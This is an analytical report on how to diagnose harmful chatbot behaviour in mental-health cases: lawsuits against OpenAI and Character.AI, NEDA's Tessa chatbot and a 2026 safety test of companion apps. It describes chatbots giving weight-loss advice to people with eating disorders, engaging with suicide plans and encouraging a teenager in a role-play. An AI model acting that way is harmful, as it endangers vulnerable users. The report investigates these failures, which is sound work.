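On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for making unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. To prove this, the states will need evidence of what OpenAI knew, which could include internal tests that an engineer would also want to see. But the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent accounts of how ChatGPT behaves.

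Florida sued first, on June 1 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026), and Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon's complaint cites an outside test by the Youth AI Safety Institute in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no resource of any kind in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that warranted a crisis response. Citing this result in a complaint doesn't make it stronger evidence than the test itself provides. Oregon also cites Adam Raine's death, but the test can't explain the replies he got because he died in April 2025, 16 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens.

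Regulators may obtain internal records before any of these cases reaches trial. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user engagement, minors, model sycophancy and company policies, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

Courts can also order OpenAI to hand over chats it wants to withhold. In a copyright case, OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a judge upheld an order to produce the entire sample in January 2026. In the suicide cases, a similar sample could show how often the model gave harmful replies. But the privacy objection would be stronger, and anonymized logs would not show what happened in any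 one plaintiff's account.

### Three allegations from the Habib complaint

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His parents sued OpenAI that October. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies, until he became interested in Stoicism in January. The three allegations below are the family's account, and no court has tested them.

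The parents allege that at about 2:10 a.m. on March 30 Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. This allegation is a fairly strong C because it gives a time and the parents know first-hand that no warning reached them. A timestamped copy of the chat would confirm the message. To explain the lack of an alert, an investigator would need the classifier's score for that message, the threshold in force that night, any entry in the human review queue and the log of outgoing notifications. A low score would mean that the detector missed an explicit risk. If the score was high and no alert was sent, that would suggest a problem with the escalation rules.

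In LBCI's Arabic report *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, the family also states that OpenAI had recorded his age. The account record could confirm that and would show whether a parent had linked an account that could receive alerts. None of these records would explain ChatGPT's reply to him, which needs a separate diagnosis.

The family also alleges that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped Mathias schedule an Instagram post to appear afterwards. This allegation is another C, since the chat would confirm or refute it. It is much harder to interpret, because scheduling a post is an ordinary task. The decisive record is the exact text the model received with the request. If that text contained nothing from March 30 and no other warning sign, the model could not have detected the danger, and the investigator should look at how the service carries information between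 chats. If it did contain warning signs, the investigator would have to rerun the request many times, with and without a prompt to consider the user's safety, to find out whether the model failed to connect those signs to the request or connected them and helped anyway.

The broadest allegation is that ChatGPT steered Mathias from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organizations representing the family, says the chatbot led him into these conversations "unprompted". The individual quotations in the family's statement are C claims, but "unprompted" is a D claim because it describes three months of conversation in which each reply depended partly on what he had written. The full chats, including his messages and the memory notes, would show who introduced each subject. Investigators could then restart the early conversations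 many times with a simulated user who asks only neutral questions. If the model often drifted toward the same ideas with memory off, that would be good evidence that it is disposed to do so. If it drifted only with memory on, the product's design would be part of the cause.

The model version is especially important in this case. Tech Justice Law expects the suit to join JCCP 5431, where its claims concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o. But Reuters reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Mathias's conversations about philosophy ran from January to April. If he was using GPT-4o in January, he was probably using a different model by March 30. The logs might then help show whether the model contributed. A sudden change in the replies at the switch would implicate the model, while a steady drift across both models would suggest that something else contributed, such as the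 memory feature or his own messages.

LBCI reported that a police investigation identified prolonged exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor in his death. The police report could confirm that investigators reached this conclusion, but because it concerns the cause of death, it would not show why ChatGPT wrote what it did.

### Records that would separate the three causes

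An investigator with a court order, or a company willing to cooperate, should ask for:

- The exact model version and settings behind every reply. Without these, nobody knows which model to test.
- The complete text that the model received at each turn, including the system prompt, memory notes and any information about age, along with whatever the service had cut from the history.
- A preserved copy of that model version, or supervised access to it, for rerunning the conversation.
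- A random sample of similar conversations with the same version, to show whether the reply was typical or a rare piece of bad luck.
- The specification and the guidelines for rating replies during training, as they stood at the time, to compare with what the model wrote.
- Results of crisis tests from before the release, particularly tests of long conversations, which could show that the model had the necessary skill or that the developer already knew it didn't.
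- Classifier scores, thresholds and resulting actions for the whole conversation.
- Records of human review, notifications and linked accounts, to show whether a person saw the conversation and whether the service had anyone to alert.
- A log of changes to the model and the app, with dates and the names of those who approved them. If the replies got worse overnight, this is the quickest way to find out what changed.
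- A record of what the user saw on the screen, including helpline banners, blocked replies and any earlier versions of a reply that the user had asked the chatbot to write again.

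## Diagnosing the Tessa eating-disorder chatbot

Outsiders have almost none of these records for Tessa. The case is still easier to diagnose than those in the lawsuits, because researchers published two detailed studies of an earlier version of the chatbot, and NEDA and Cass each gave journalists facts that weaken the other's account.

### The scripted program and its trial

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online course that uses cognitive behavioral therapy to prevent eating disorders. The course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge, and that time made the course too expensive to offer widely. After receiving NEDA funding in 2018, Fitzsimmons-Craft's team turned the course into Body Positive, an introduction and eight scripted conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder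 but did not have one. X2AI, which later became Cass, supplied the chatbot platform.

The team tested the program on 700 high-risk women, giving 352 the chatbot and putting 348 on a waiting list. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports that after six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further in the chatbot group, a small effect. Overall eating-disorder symptoms had also fallen further in that group at three months, but not at six, and the researchers found no difference in depression, anxiety or the belief that thinness is ideal.

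The result for new cases was more impressive. At six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high with the chatbot as on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). If 90 in 100 women on the waiting list had stayed free of one, that ratio would mean about 95 in 100 with the chatbot. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research advisory council, called the study's structure "very preliminary", because comparison with a waiting list shows only whether the chatbot is better than nothing.

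### What the scripted version could understand

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when users typed things the script's writers had not foreseen. The team collected 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, most of whom came through social media rather than the study's screening survey. The chatbot led users through the conversations in a fixed order. It reacted to certain keywords, and a proprietary algorithm sorted some answers into positive, negative or unsure so that the script could branch. Otherwise it mostly sent the next line, whatever the user had written.

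Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies. One user answered never, another said when they were underweight, and a third said when they ignored their body altogether. Tessa gave all three the same message congratulating them on recognizing a moment of confidence. When it asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user proposed not eating, and Tessa's scripted reply praised their hard work.

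Tessa also raised false alarms. One user wrote that they would move on from negative conversations about their body because they were only hurting themselves by having them. The phrase matched a keyword in X2AI's crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said they had none, but the exchange kept repeating itself for another ten lines until the user left and did not come back. The sorting algorithm made simpler mistakes, such as treating "No, sorry" as a yes.

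This is a very clear case of a missing capability, because the chatbot often had only one reply to give, however dangerous the user's answer was. The program had no general understanding of language, so no prompt would have helped, and the concept of disposition hardly applies to it.

The researchers could still make the missing capability less dangerous through design changes. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, so Tessa would have responded to the user who proposed not eating by thanking them for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new reply still did not address the proposal. The researchers kept the crisis module on despite its false alarms, in case it caught a real emergency, and switched off other keywords that kept interrupting the program.

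Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, citing its sorting algorithm and an inappropriately cheerful reply. They are right about the algorithm, and Chan and colleagues call the chatbot a hybrid. But a fixed script explains the cheerful reply, and Chan's team listed the algorithm among its remedies for such replies. The algorithm chose between lines that people had written, so it could not have composed diet advice.

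Seven members of the team reviewed the transcripts each month. From March 10, 2020, after many corrections, they reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments and found only several minor errors. They had no scoring rubric and did not measure how often reviewers agreed, so this is fairly weak evidence that the program had become safe. An earlier abstract of the study also reported no evidence that fixing the errors improved users' outcomes. Chan and colleagues recommended regular transcript review even for a finished program, which looks like very good advice in hindsight. They warned that any later change might introduce new problems, as had happened when a new system-wide reminder stopped users from opting out of messages.

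### The upgrade and the shutdown

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that the charity meant it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for those it deemed to have one. But shortly before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA had agreed to also offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder. So it's unclear whom the public version was supposed to serve, even before anyone changed the software.

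Later that year, Cass added the generative feature to its chatbots, including Tessa. The exact date is not public, which makes the October 2022 complaint about "unhealthy" snacks harder to interpret. Rauws and the original designers may both be right if someone other than the designers prewrote the text. Chan and colleagues mention ready-made modules from X2AI's wider platform, and the snack advice could have come from a similar module, though nobody has confirmed this.

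Rauws told Michigan Public about another incident in early 2023. He said NEDA had notified Cass that an answer from the generative feature fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. He gave no details, citing user privacy, and NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know what he was referring to. If Rauws is right, NEDA had a warning months before Maxwell's chat, although it could not have known from a bad answer alone that software had written it.

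Tessa's audience then changed. On March 31, 2023, NEDA's board chair told helpline staff, who had just unionized, that the charity would wind down the helpline "with a transition to Tessa". KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* quotes a recording of the call. Thompson later denied that Tessa was a replacement. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, whereas about 5,200 had used Tessa since its launch. Whatever NEDA intended, people who heard that a chatbot was replacing the helpline would naturally ask it the questions they would have asked the helpline.

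Maxwell posted on Monday, May 29, about her conversation with Tessa, which had given her a weekly weight-loss target and recommended calorie tracking and frequent weighing. According to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023), a NEDA vice president commented that this was "a flat out lie", then deleted her comments after Maxwell sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, also tested Tessa. She wrote that she had gained a lot of weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised against weight loss because she had an eating disorder. Tessa replied with advice on losing weight sustainably. When Conason asked how many calories to cut, it gave her a number.

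A third tester, who worked for an eating-disorder treatment company, showed The Daily Dot a similar reply. The evidence that Tessa gave this advice is strong, because journalists at the Journal reviewed Maxwell's screenshots and other people reproduced the fault before NEDA took the chatbot down on May 30.

### From "hacked" to generative

The first explanations were wrong or incomplete. Thompson told The Daily Dot that Tessa was an "algorithmic program" and "not a highly functional AI system", and that NEDA was looking for a bug. The charity later told Cheddar that someone had "hacked" the chatbot, and that its arrangement with Cass allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Journalists initially described Tessa similarly. WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) and The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating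 Disorders* (2023) both contrast it with generative systems such as ChatGPT. Both relied on Fitzsimmons-Craft's description, which was accurate for the program she had built but out of date, as she was no longer involved in its development.

When the Journal asked Rauws whether Cass had added any AI to Tessa, he replied that some of the company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. After reading Maxwell's chat, Fitzsimmons-Craft told reporters that a bug or a newly enabled feature seemed to have given Tessa "some ChatGPT-like functionality", according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023). Rauws then confirmed to the Journal that Cass had added generative AI to Tessa in 2022, and the Journal published its corrected account on June 7. His admission is more credible than the earlier denials because it damaged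 his own company.

A tester who stayed within Tessa's old program could easily have missed the new feature and reasonably concluded that nothing had changed. WIRED's reporter messaged Tessa before the shutdown and got only the script, with repeated requests to accept the terms of service and a line about the next Body Positive session.

The hacking theory fits the known chats poorly. Conason asked questions that her clients ask, and Maxwell asked how to lose weight safely without setting off her eating disorder. Rauws told HuffPost, in *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), that other users had behaved like "bad actors" during a 600% surge in traffic, but he distinguished them from people who had tested the service out of concern. Hostile traffic may well have occurred, but it doesn't explain the replies that Conason and Maxwell got without needing a trick.

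### The contract and the 0.1% figure

Cass says the contract covered the upgrade, and NEDA says nobody told it about the upgrade. Both claims could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at Cass described this one to NEDA. Neither side appears to have published the contract, so both claims stay at grade C.

NEDA's behavior gives its account some support. On June 4, days after the shutdown, Thompson told The New York Times that the charity was still waiting for an explanation of how the advice had entered "a closed program" (*A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss*, 2023). A chief executive who knew about the generative feature would have had little reason to keep denying it in public. But this is evidence only about what Thompson knew, and it doesn't rule out an unread notice from Cass or a clause that a colleague had signed.

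The failure was one of system design, however the dispute is resolved. If Cass changed the product without telling its client, change control failed at Cass. If NEDA had agreed to such changes and did not check them, change control failed at NEDA too. The contract would mainly show who was responsible.

The two organizations agreed on a failure rate of 0.1%, but neither interpreted it carefully enough. Cass found about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over the holiday weekend. Rauws told the Times that the generative feature had broken its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. But if the 25,000 included scripted lines and users' own messages, as the word "exchanged" suggests, the feature's own error rate was higher. If, hypothetically, 500 of the messages were generated answers to questions about food or weight, the 25 failures would be 5% of those answers.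 Cass also decided which messages counted as harmful and has not published its criteria.

Thompson also said that the 5,200 earlier users had made no complaints to NEDA. This is hard to reconcile with the October 2022 screenshots, which NEDA had passed along.

### Why ordinary diet advice is harmful here

Most of Tessa's recommendations would be unremarkable in a leaflet at a doctor's office. Doctors told the Journal that Tessa's weight-loss target could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. A fact-checker who knew nothing about the user might therefore have approved the advice.

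A person with an eating disorder may already be counting calories and weighing themselves compulsively, so recommending these habits endorses the symptoms. Kendrin Sonneville, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Times that treatment involves learning to trust the body's own signals about eating, whereas calorie counting relies on external rules. She also warned that people fixated on weight control can take innocent nutrition advice to an extreme. A moderate limit therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because the reader may not be able to keep to it.

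Body size is a poor guide to who is at risk. Conason pointed out that the vast majority of people with eating disorders are not underweight, and that weight gain can be a sign of successful treatment, though patients find it very hard to tolerate. Someone who writes that they have gained weight and hate their body may be recovering, but Tessa's reply to Conason treated the weight gain as the problem to solve.

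Cass had added disclaimers, and Rauws noted that Tessa recommended consulting a healthcare provider. This recommendation made little sense in Conason's chat, because she had already told Tessa what her therapist advised, and Tessa gave her the opposite advice before suggesting that she ask a professional.

### Diagnosing the generated replies

Conason stated her eating disorder outright, so missed hints can't explain the failure in her chat. The model had no need to infer the disorder, unless the service failed to pass her words on. Maxwell also mentioned hers several times. According to the Times, Tessa suggested a tool for measuring body fat, and when Maxwell replied that she had used one during her eating disorder, it suggested where to buy one.

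The model may have lacked the information that diet advice is dangerous for such a user, or it may have had that information and still tended to answer weight questions in the usual way. Asking it about the danger in a new chat would have helped distinguish these explanations, but there is no sign that anyone did so before the shutdown.

Whether Cass told the model who its users were is just as uncertain. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* quotes a chat in which Tessa described its role as supporting people who are struggling with eating disorders. That description might have come from a system prompt, but Maxwell had just asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, and a generative model could easily have reused the wording of her question. The description also doesn't match Body Positive, which the researchers designed for people who did not yet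 have a disorder.

Even with a correct description of its users, Tessa might have given weight-loss advice unless a rule prohibited it. Rauws said that Tessa had many guardrails, that Cass restricted it to certain topics, and that its data came from authoritative sources. These precautions could have worked as intended and still let the advice through, since authoritative sources written for the general public recommend moderate calorie deficits. If Cass's rules required only that answers be reputable and about health, the model would have been following a bad specification. If the rules prohibited weight-loss advice, either the model failed to follow them or a filter failed.

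Investigators with the original model and prompt could easily run the most useful experiment. They could send Conason's opening message 100 times with Cass's instructions, and another 100 times after adding that users may have eating disorders and must not receive weight-loss advice. If the replies improved a lot, Cass's instructions had left out something important. If they stayed bad, Cass would probably have needed a different model, or no generative feature at all. Later audits have asked general-purpose chatbots about eating disorders, but their results can't show what Cass's model could do.

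Cass has not published the model's name and version, the prompt, or the logs. Without the logs, nobody outside the company can check the count of 25, see whether a filter flagged any of those replies, or confirm which component wrote each one. NEDA said it had found an underlying issue, according to WMAR, but did not say what it was.

The record does support the narrower conclusion that someone gave a vulnerable group a component with no published test. The trial had tested scripted conversations, and Sharp and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to a generative chatbot or even to an upgraded version of the same software. The trial's participants were women without an eating disorder, so by May 2023 both the software and many of its users differed from those in the study. Cass may have run private tests. Rauws said the feature did well in most cases and that the company fixed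 flaws in less than an hour once users pointed them out. Under that procedure, a user has to receive bad advice before the company can correct it.

Routine review would have taken little time. Chan and colleagues' reviewers each read 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less. At that speed, one person could read all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend in about 13 hours, and traffic before that weekend was far lighter. Reviewing even a sample after the 2022 upgrade would probably have shown that Tessa was writing sentences nobody had scripted, though rare diet advice might have taken longer to find.

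NEDA told Upworthy Science that Tessa would return only with the original rule-based approach, and Thompson told the Journal that NEDA and the researchers would first revalidate all its content. Removing the generative feature would prevent improvised diet advice, but the scripted program would still have trouble understanding a user who described an eating disorder. NEDA would need to either exclude such users or test a program designed for them. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach, testing another rule-based chatbot in a randomized trial among people waiting for eating-disorder treatment.

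## Diagnosing the Character.AI cases

Tessa had a single purpose, so its diet advice was easy to recognize as out of place. On Character.AI, users create many kinds of characters, including lovers, bullies and therapists, and a reply can suit the character yet still endanger the user. Most of the public evidence about such replies comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit that settled before any court tested the facts.

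### The conversations in the complaint

In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium*, Garcia (2024) alleges that her son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. By June he had become noticeably withdrawn. A therapist saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, but did not know about the chatbot. His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024, after he got into trouble at school. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide.

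Garcia describes three of her son's conversations. In one from 2023, a character allegedly ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and made the exchange sexual. In another, the Daenerys character allegedly kept returning to suicide after he had mentioned it, asked whether he had a plan, and dismissed a doubt he voiced instead of urging him to stop. In the final exchange, he asked the character what would happen if he could come home to her right away, and it encouraged him to.

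These allegations come with screenshots, which are fairly good evidence of what was on his screen. But Garcia believes that Character.AI lets users edit a character's replies. The word "edited" appears under some replies in the chats she recovered, and she cannot see the originals. Even one edit could mislead an investigator, because an altered reply can influence all the later ones. The company's logs might show the original wording.

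Testing the current service would not settle the matter, because the model has changed. Garcia, citing press reports, says Character.AI used to train its own model, partly on users' conversations, but switched in 2024 to building on other developers' models. Sewell's conversations took place before the reported switch.

### The company's defense and the 2025 ruling

Character Technologies, the company behind the service, asked the court to dismiss the suit. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) summarizes its main arguments. The company claimed that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what the characters write, and that product liability law does not apply to a service or to intangible ideas. It also denied that it owed Sewell a legal duty. Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech, not a chatbot's predicted text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot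 Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

One of these arguments may help explain why the chatbot wrote what it did. According to Calvert's summary, the company argued in part that the changes Garcia wanted would make the characters less engaging and seem far less real. The company probably intended that realism, since it defended it in court. If so, lifelike role-play was part of the specification, and the model was doing what its developer wanted when it stayed in character.

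In its May 2025 *Order*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let her other claims against the company proceed. The court was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output is speech. It also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk, which was enough to allege a duty of care.

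Lawyers disagree about whether this ruling treated the chatbot as a product, and Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says it did. The order's wording supports a position between the two sides. Assuming the allegations were true, the court held that Character.AI is a product for Garcia's claims "so far as" they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

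The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida distinguished between app and expression, which does not match the distinction between system design and disposition. The court listed four complaints about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. The first three are clearly about system design. But the mannerisms include words such as "Uhm", which the model generates, so they may come from its training. When the court considered Google's liability, it also accepted as adequately alleged that the model's humanlike nature made the whole app defective.

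After the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle families' suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Calvert mentions a December 2024 Texas complaint about two other minors.

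### Did the model miss the danger?

The final exchange is the least useful evidence for finding the cause, though it may look like the strongest evidence against the chatbot. A promise to come home is an ordinary message to a lover. To recognize it as suicidal, the model would have needed the earlier conversations, and it is unclear how much of them the model received. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) criticized chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If memory worked that way on her son's account, the model may have received more signs of risk than the last few messages contain.

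The phrase about coming home was ambiguous even in context. In an earlier conversation that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida quotes, Sewell told the Daenerys character that he would keep living and keep trying to get back to her, so the reunion was then a reason to stay alive. He had also just spent five days without his phone, so coming home could have meant returning to the app. A missing capability or missing context might explain the encouraging reply.

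Neither explanation fits the conversation about a plan nearly as well. Whether a suicidal person has a plan is a standard question in a risk assessment, and a chatbot that asks it has responded to the subject of suicide, whatever is going on inside the model. If the screenshots are accurate, the dangerous part of the conversation came after that question.

The character may also have discouraged him at least once. The court's order includes a conversation in which Sewell wrote "I won't. Just for you" and then asked the character not to hurt itself "either". The order does not include the preceding message, but his answer makes most sense if the character had just asked him not to hurt himself. Garcia mentions no such request in her descriptions of the chats about suicide, though as a plaintiff she has little reason to draw attention to one.

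If the character did ask, the model could produce a protective reply without leaving its role. If the character discouraged suicide when he stated it plainly but encouraged him when he used a euphemism, the model may have missed the euphemism. But some of the alleged replies to his explicit statements don't fit that pattern, so a missed euphemism can explain only part of the record.

### A tendency to continue the scene

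After Sewell's promise, when a person might have stopped pretending, the character returned to the love story and asked him to promise romantic loyalty as well. A disposition to continue the scene would explain this well. The 2023 conversation that allegedly turned sexual after he said he wanted to die followed a similar course, and Garcia says that his aunt had the same experience when she tested the service after his death. Her test makes it less likely that the reply was a one-off, but she was looking for the fault and may have steered the conversation towards it.

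The plaintiff's team ran another test in June 2024, on an account whose user claimed to be 13. A character urged the user to leave the real world and join it. Its messages mentioned danger, but when the user said they didn't want to be here anymore, the character repeated the invitation. Garcia concludes that the chatbot recognized the danger. It may have, but in a fantasy story the words "too dangerous" may only be part of the plot. Investigators could check by pausing the story and asking the same model, in a new chat, whether the user might be at risk.

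Little is publicly known about the training that might have produced such a disposition. Garcia quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders, who told The Washington Post in 2022 that he loved "presenting language models in a very raw form". A model with little safety training would tend to continue a tragic romance by keeping the story tragic. But Shazeer made the remark more than a year before Sewell's death, and the company may have added safety training in between.

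### Personas, age checks and intervention

The persona might also have kept the chatbot in its role. A user creates a character by filling in a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer definition that often contains sample dialogue. The creator writes the character's greeting, and the model generates all of the character's later messages.

In the tests that Garcia describes, these instructions constrained the characters surprisingly little. Her team created one character instructed never to kiss anyone, another instructed never to tell a story, and a third instructed never to swear. The first kissed the tester after a few exchanges, the second told a story as soon as the tester asked, and the third supplied a list of curse words. In a new chat, the third was more reluctant but still gave some.

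Garcia takes these results as proof that the company, not the creator, controls the characters. They also make it harder to blame a dangerous reply on a persona's instructions alone, since the model's own tendencies easily overrode such instructions. But all three rules were prohibitions, and a model might ignore "never kiss anyone" and still follow "you are in love with the user", because a love story already makes romantic replies more likely. Giving Sewell's side of the conversation to the same model without the Daenerys persona would have been a more useful test.

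If the allegations are accurate, the age checks were weak. The app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until about July 2024, and Sewell mentioned his age in his chats. In August 2024 the service accepted a tester who gave a date of birth exactly 13 years earlier. Better checks might have kept Sewell out of these conversations, but weak checks do not explain why the chatbot replied as it did.

A lack of intervention better explains why the conversations could continue after explicit statements about suicide. Garcia alleges that the company neither offered Sewell help nor notified his parents. The service had filters by August 2024. During a test of just under an hour, it displayed a notice eight times that a reply broke the guidelines, and the conversation continued each time. The test concerned sexual content, and Garcia believes the company had changed its settings a month earlier, so the results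 can't establish which filters operated during Sewell's chats. They do show that the company could detect and block a bad reply without ending the conversation or alerting anyone.

The evidence therefore favors the explanation that, in the explicit conversations, the chatbot tended to continue the scene and the system did not interrupt it. It is still a serious possibility that the chatbot lacked a capability it needed in the final exchange.

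### The 2026 test of companion chatbots

Two years later, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, which compared Character.AI with another companion app, Replika, and four general assistants. On Character.AI they used three characters, a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader", all running on the service's default model. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

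The researchers replaced human users with a language model that played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each simulated user appeared at two stages of crisis, ideation (suicidal thoughts without a specific plan) and planning. The researchers collected 10 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of product, simulated user and stage, or 8 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 960 in total. They used the public interfaces, so the results include the effects of each product's instructions and filters.

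Another model, GPT-5.4, then labeled every chatbot reply for nine kinds of red flag, such as validating harmful beliefs, and seven kinds of protective behavior, such as referring the user to help. One reply could receive several flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five red flags | Average red flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
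| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The companion apps clearly did worse than three of the four general assistants. They also referred users to help far less often. At the ideation stage, 5.4% of companion conversations included a crisis referral, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. At the planning stage, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. The companion apps offered a good deal of nonjudgmental listening, though, so a user might have found them kind.

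The severity of the harm is less certain because six experts reviewed the label definitions but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned. Only two-thirds of them agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", which the researchers then revised. In the companion apps, that flag rose more than any other between ideation and planning, from 2.02 to 5.77 per conversation. Liao and colleagues also warn that a single judge may favor particular providers. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, though a bias toward that company would not explain why Claude did best.

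The scores for recognizing risk are even harder to interpret. For the three Character.AI characters, the share of conversations with full recognition fell from 61.7–88.3% at ideation to 16.7–28.3% at planning. It would be odd if a model found suicide risk harder to detect when the user described it more explicitly. However, a reply counted as recognition only if it matched the seriousness of the risk, so the score combines detection with response. The standard was also stricter at planning, because missing even one message about a plan or attempt ruled out full recognition. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% at that stage, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole drop, but a low score is poor evidence that a model can't recognize risk.

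### Companion design or a weaker model?

The data from Liao and colleagues cannot show whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. Character.AI and Claude differ in their personas, models, filters and instructions, and the test changed all of these at once. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also call the harm from companion apps "structural" and in places attribute it to designs that maximize engagement.

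The three Character.AI characters provide the only comparison on a single model, and the persona made little difference to how often serious failures occurred. The best friend and the therapist differed by 7.5 percentage points, which could be chance with 120 conversations for each. The persona did affect the kind of harm. At the ideation stage, the bully averaged 4.6 flags per conversation for shaming the user, and the best friend averaged almost none. At the planning stage, the best friend validated harmful beliefs about twice as often as the bully, perhaps because a supportive character also supports harmful plans. All three had personas, so the comparison can't show what would happen if Character.AI removed the persona altogether.

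Grok complicates the argument that companion design is to blame. It is a general assistant, and the researchers used it in its default mode, but it failed about as often as the companion apps. It produced about 60% of the general assistants' red flags, and without it their average would fall from 5.0 per conversation to about 2.7. Chatbots can therefore fail this way without being companion products, and the gap between companion apps and general assistants depends heavily on which assistants the researchers include.

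Grok's results are also hard to explain by model weakness alone. It fully recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained at least five red flags, so for Grok, at least, detecting the danger was usually not the main obstacle.

Character.AI's model may still be weaker than those behind the general assistants. Garcia reported in 2024 that the service cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 paying subscribers, which would give any company a reason to prefer a cheaper model. Liao and colleagues did not run the two tests needed to separate the explanations, which are to run Character.AI's personas on a stronger model and to run Character.AI's model without personas.

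The test has limited relevance to Sewell's case because the model was different and 20 turns with a simulated stranger can't reproduce much of a ten-month attachment. But one of the published conversations closely resembles the filter tests of 2024. A simulated user discussed a suicide plan with the best-friend character until a content filter interrupted at turn 18. The conversation resumed on the next turn, and the character continued to engage with the plan. No crisis resource appeared at any point. The model's disposition may explain the character's replies, but the system was designed to let the conversation resume without offering help.

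## Diagnosing Raine v. OpenAI

ChatGPT was not playing a romantic role in its conversations with Adam Raine. Both sides say it told him many times to get help, but if his parents' excerpts are accurate, it also helped him prepare for his death. A diagnosis has to explain both behaviors.

### What the Raines allege

The most detailed public account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025. No court has tested its claims, but it quotes many dated messages that could be checked against the logs. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish homework. He also asked about medical careers and California's rules for teenage drivers.

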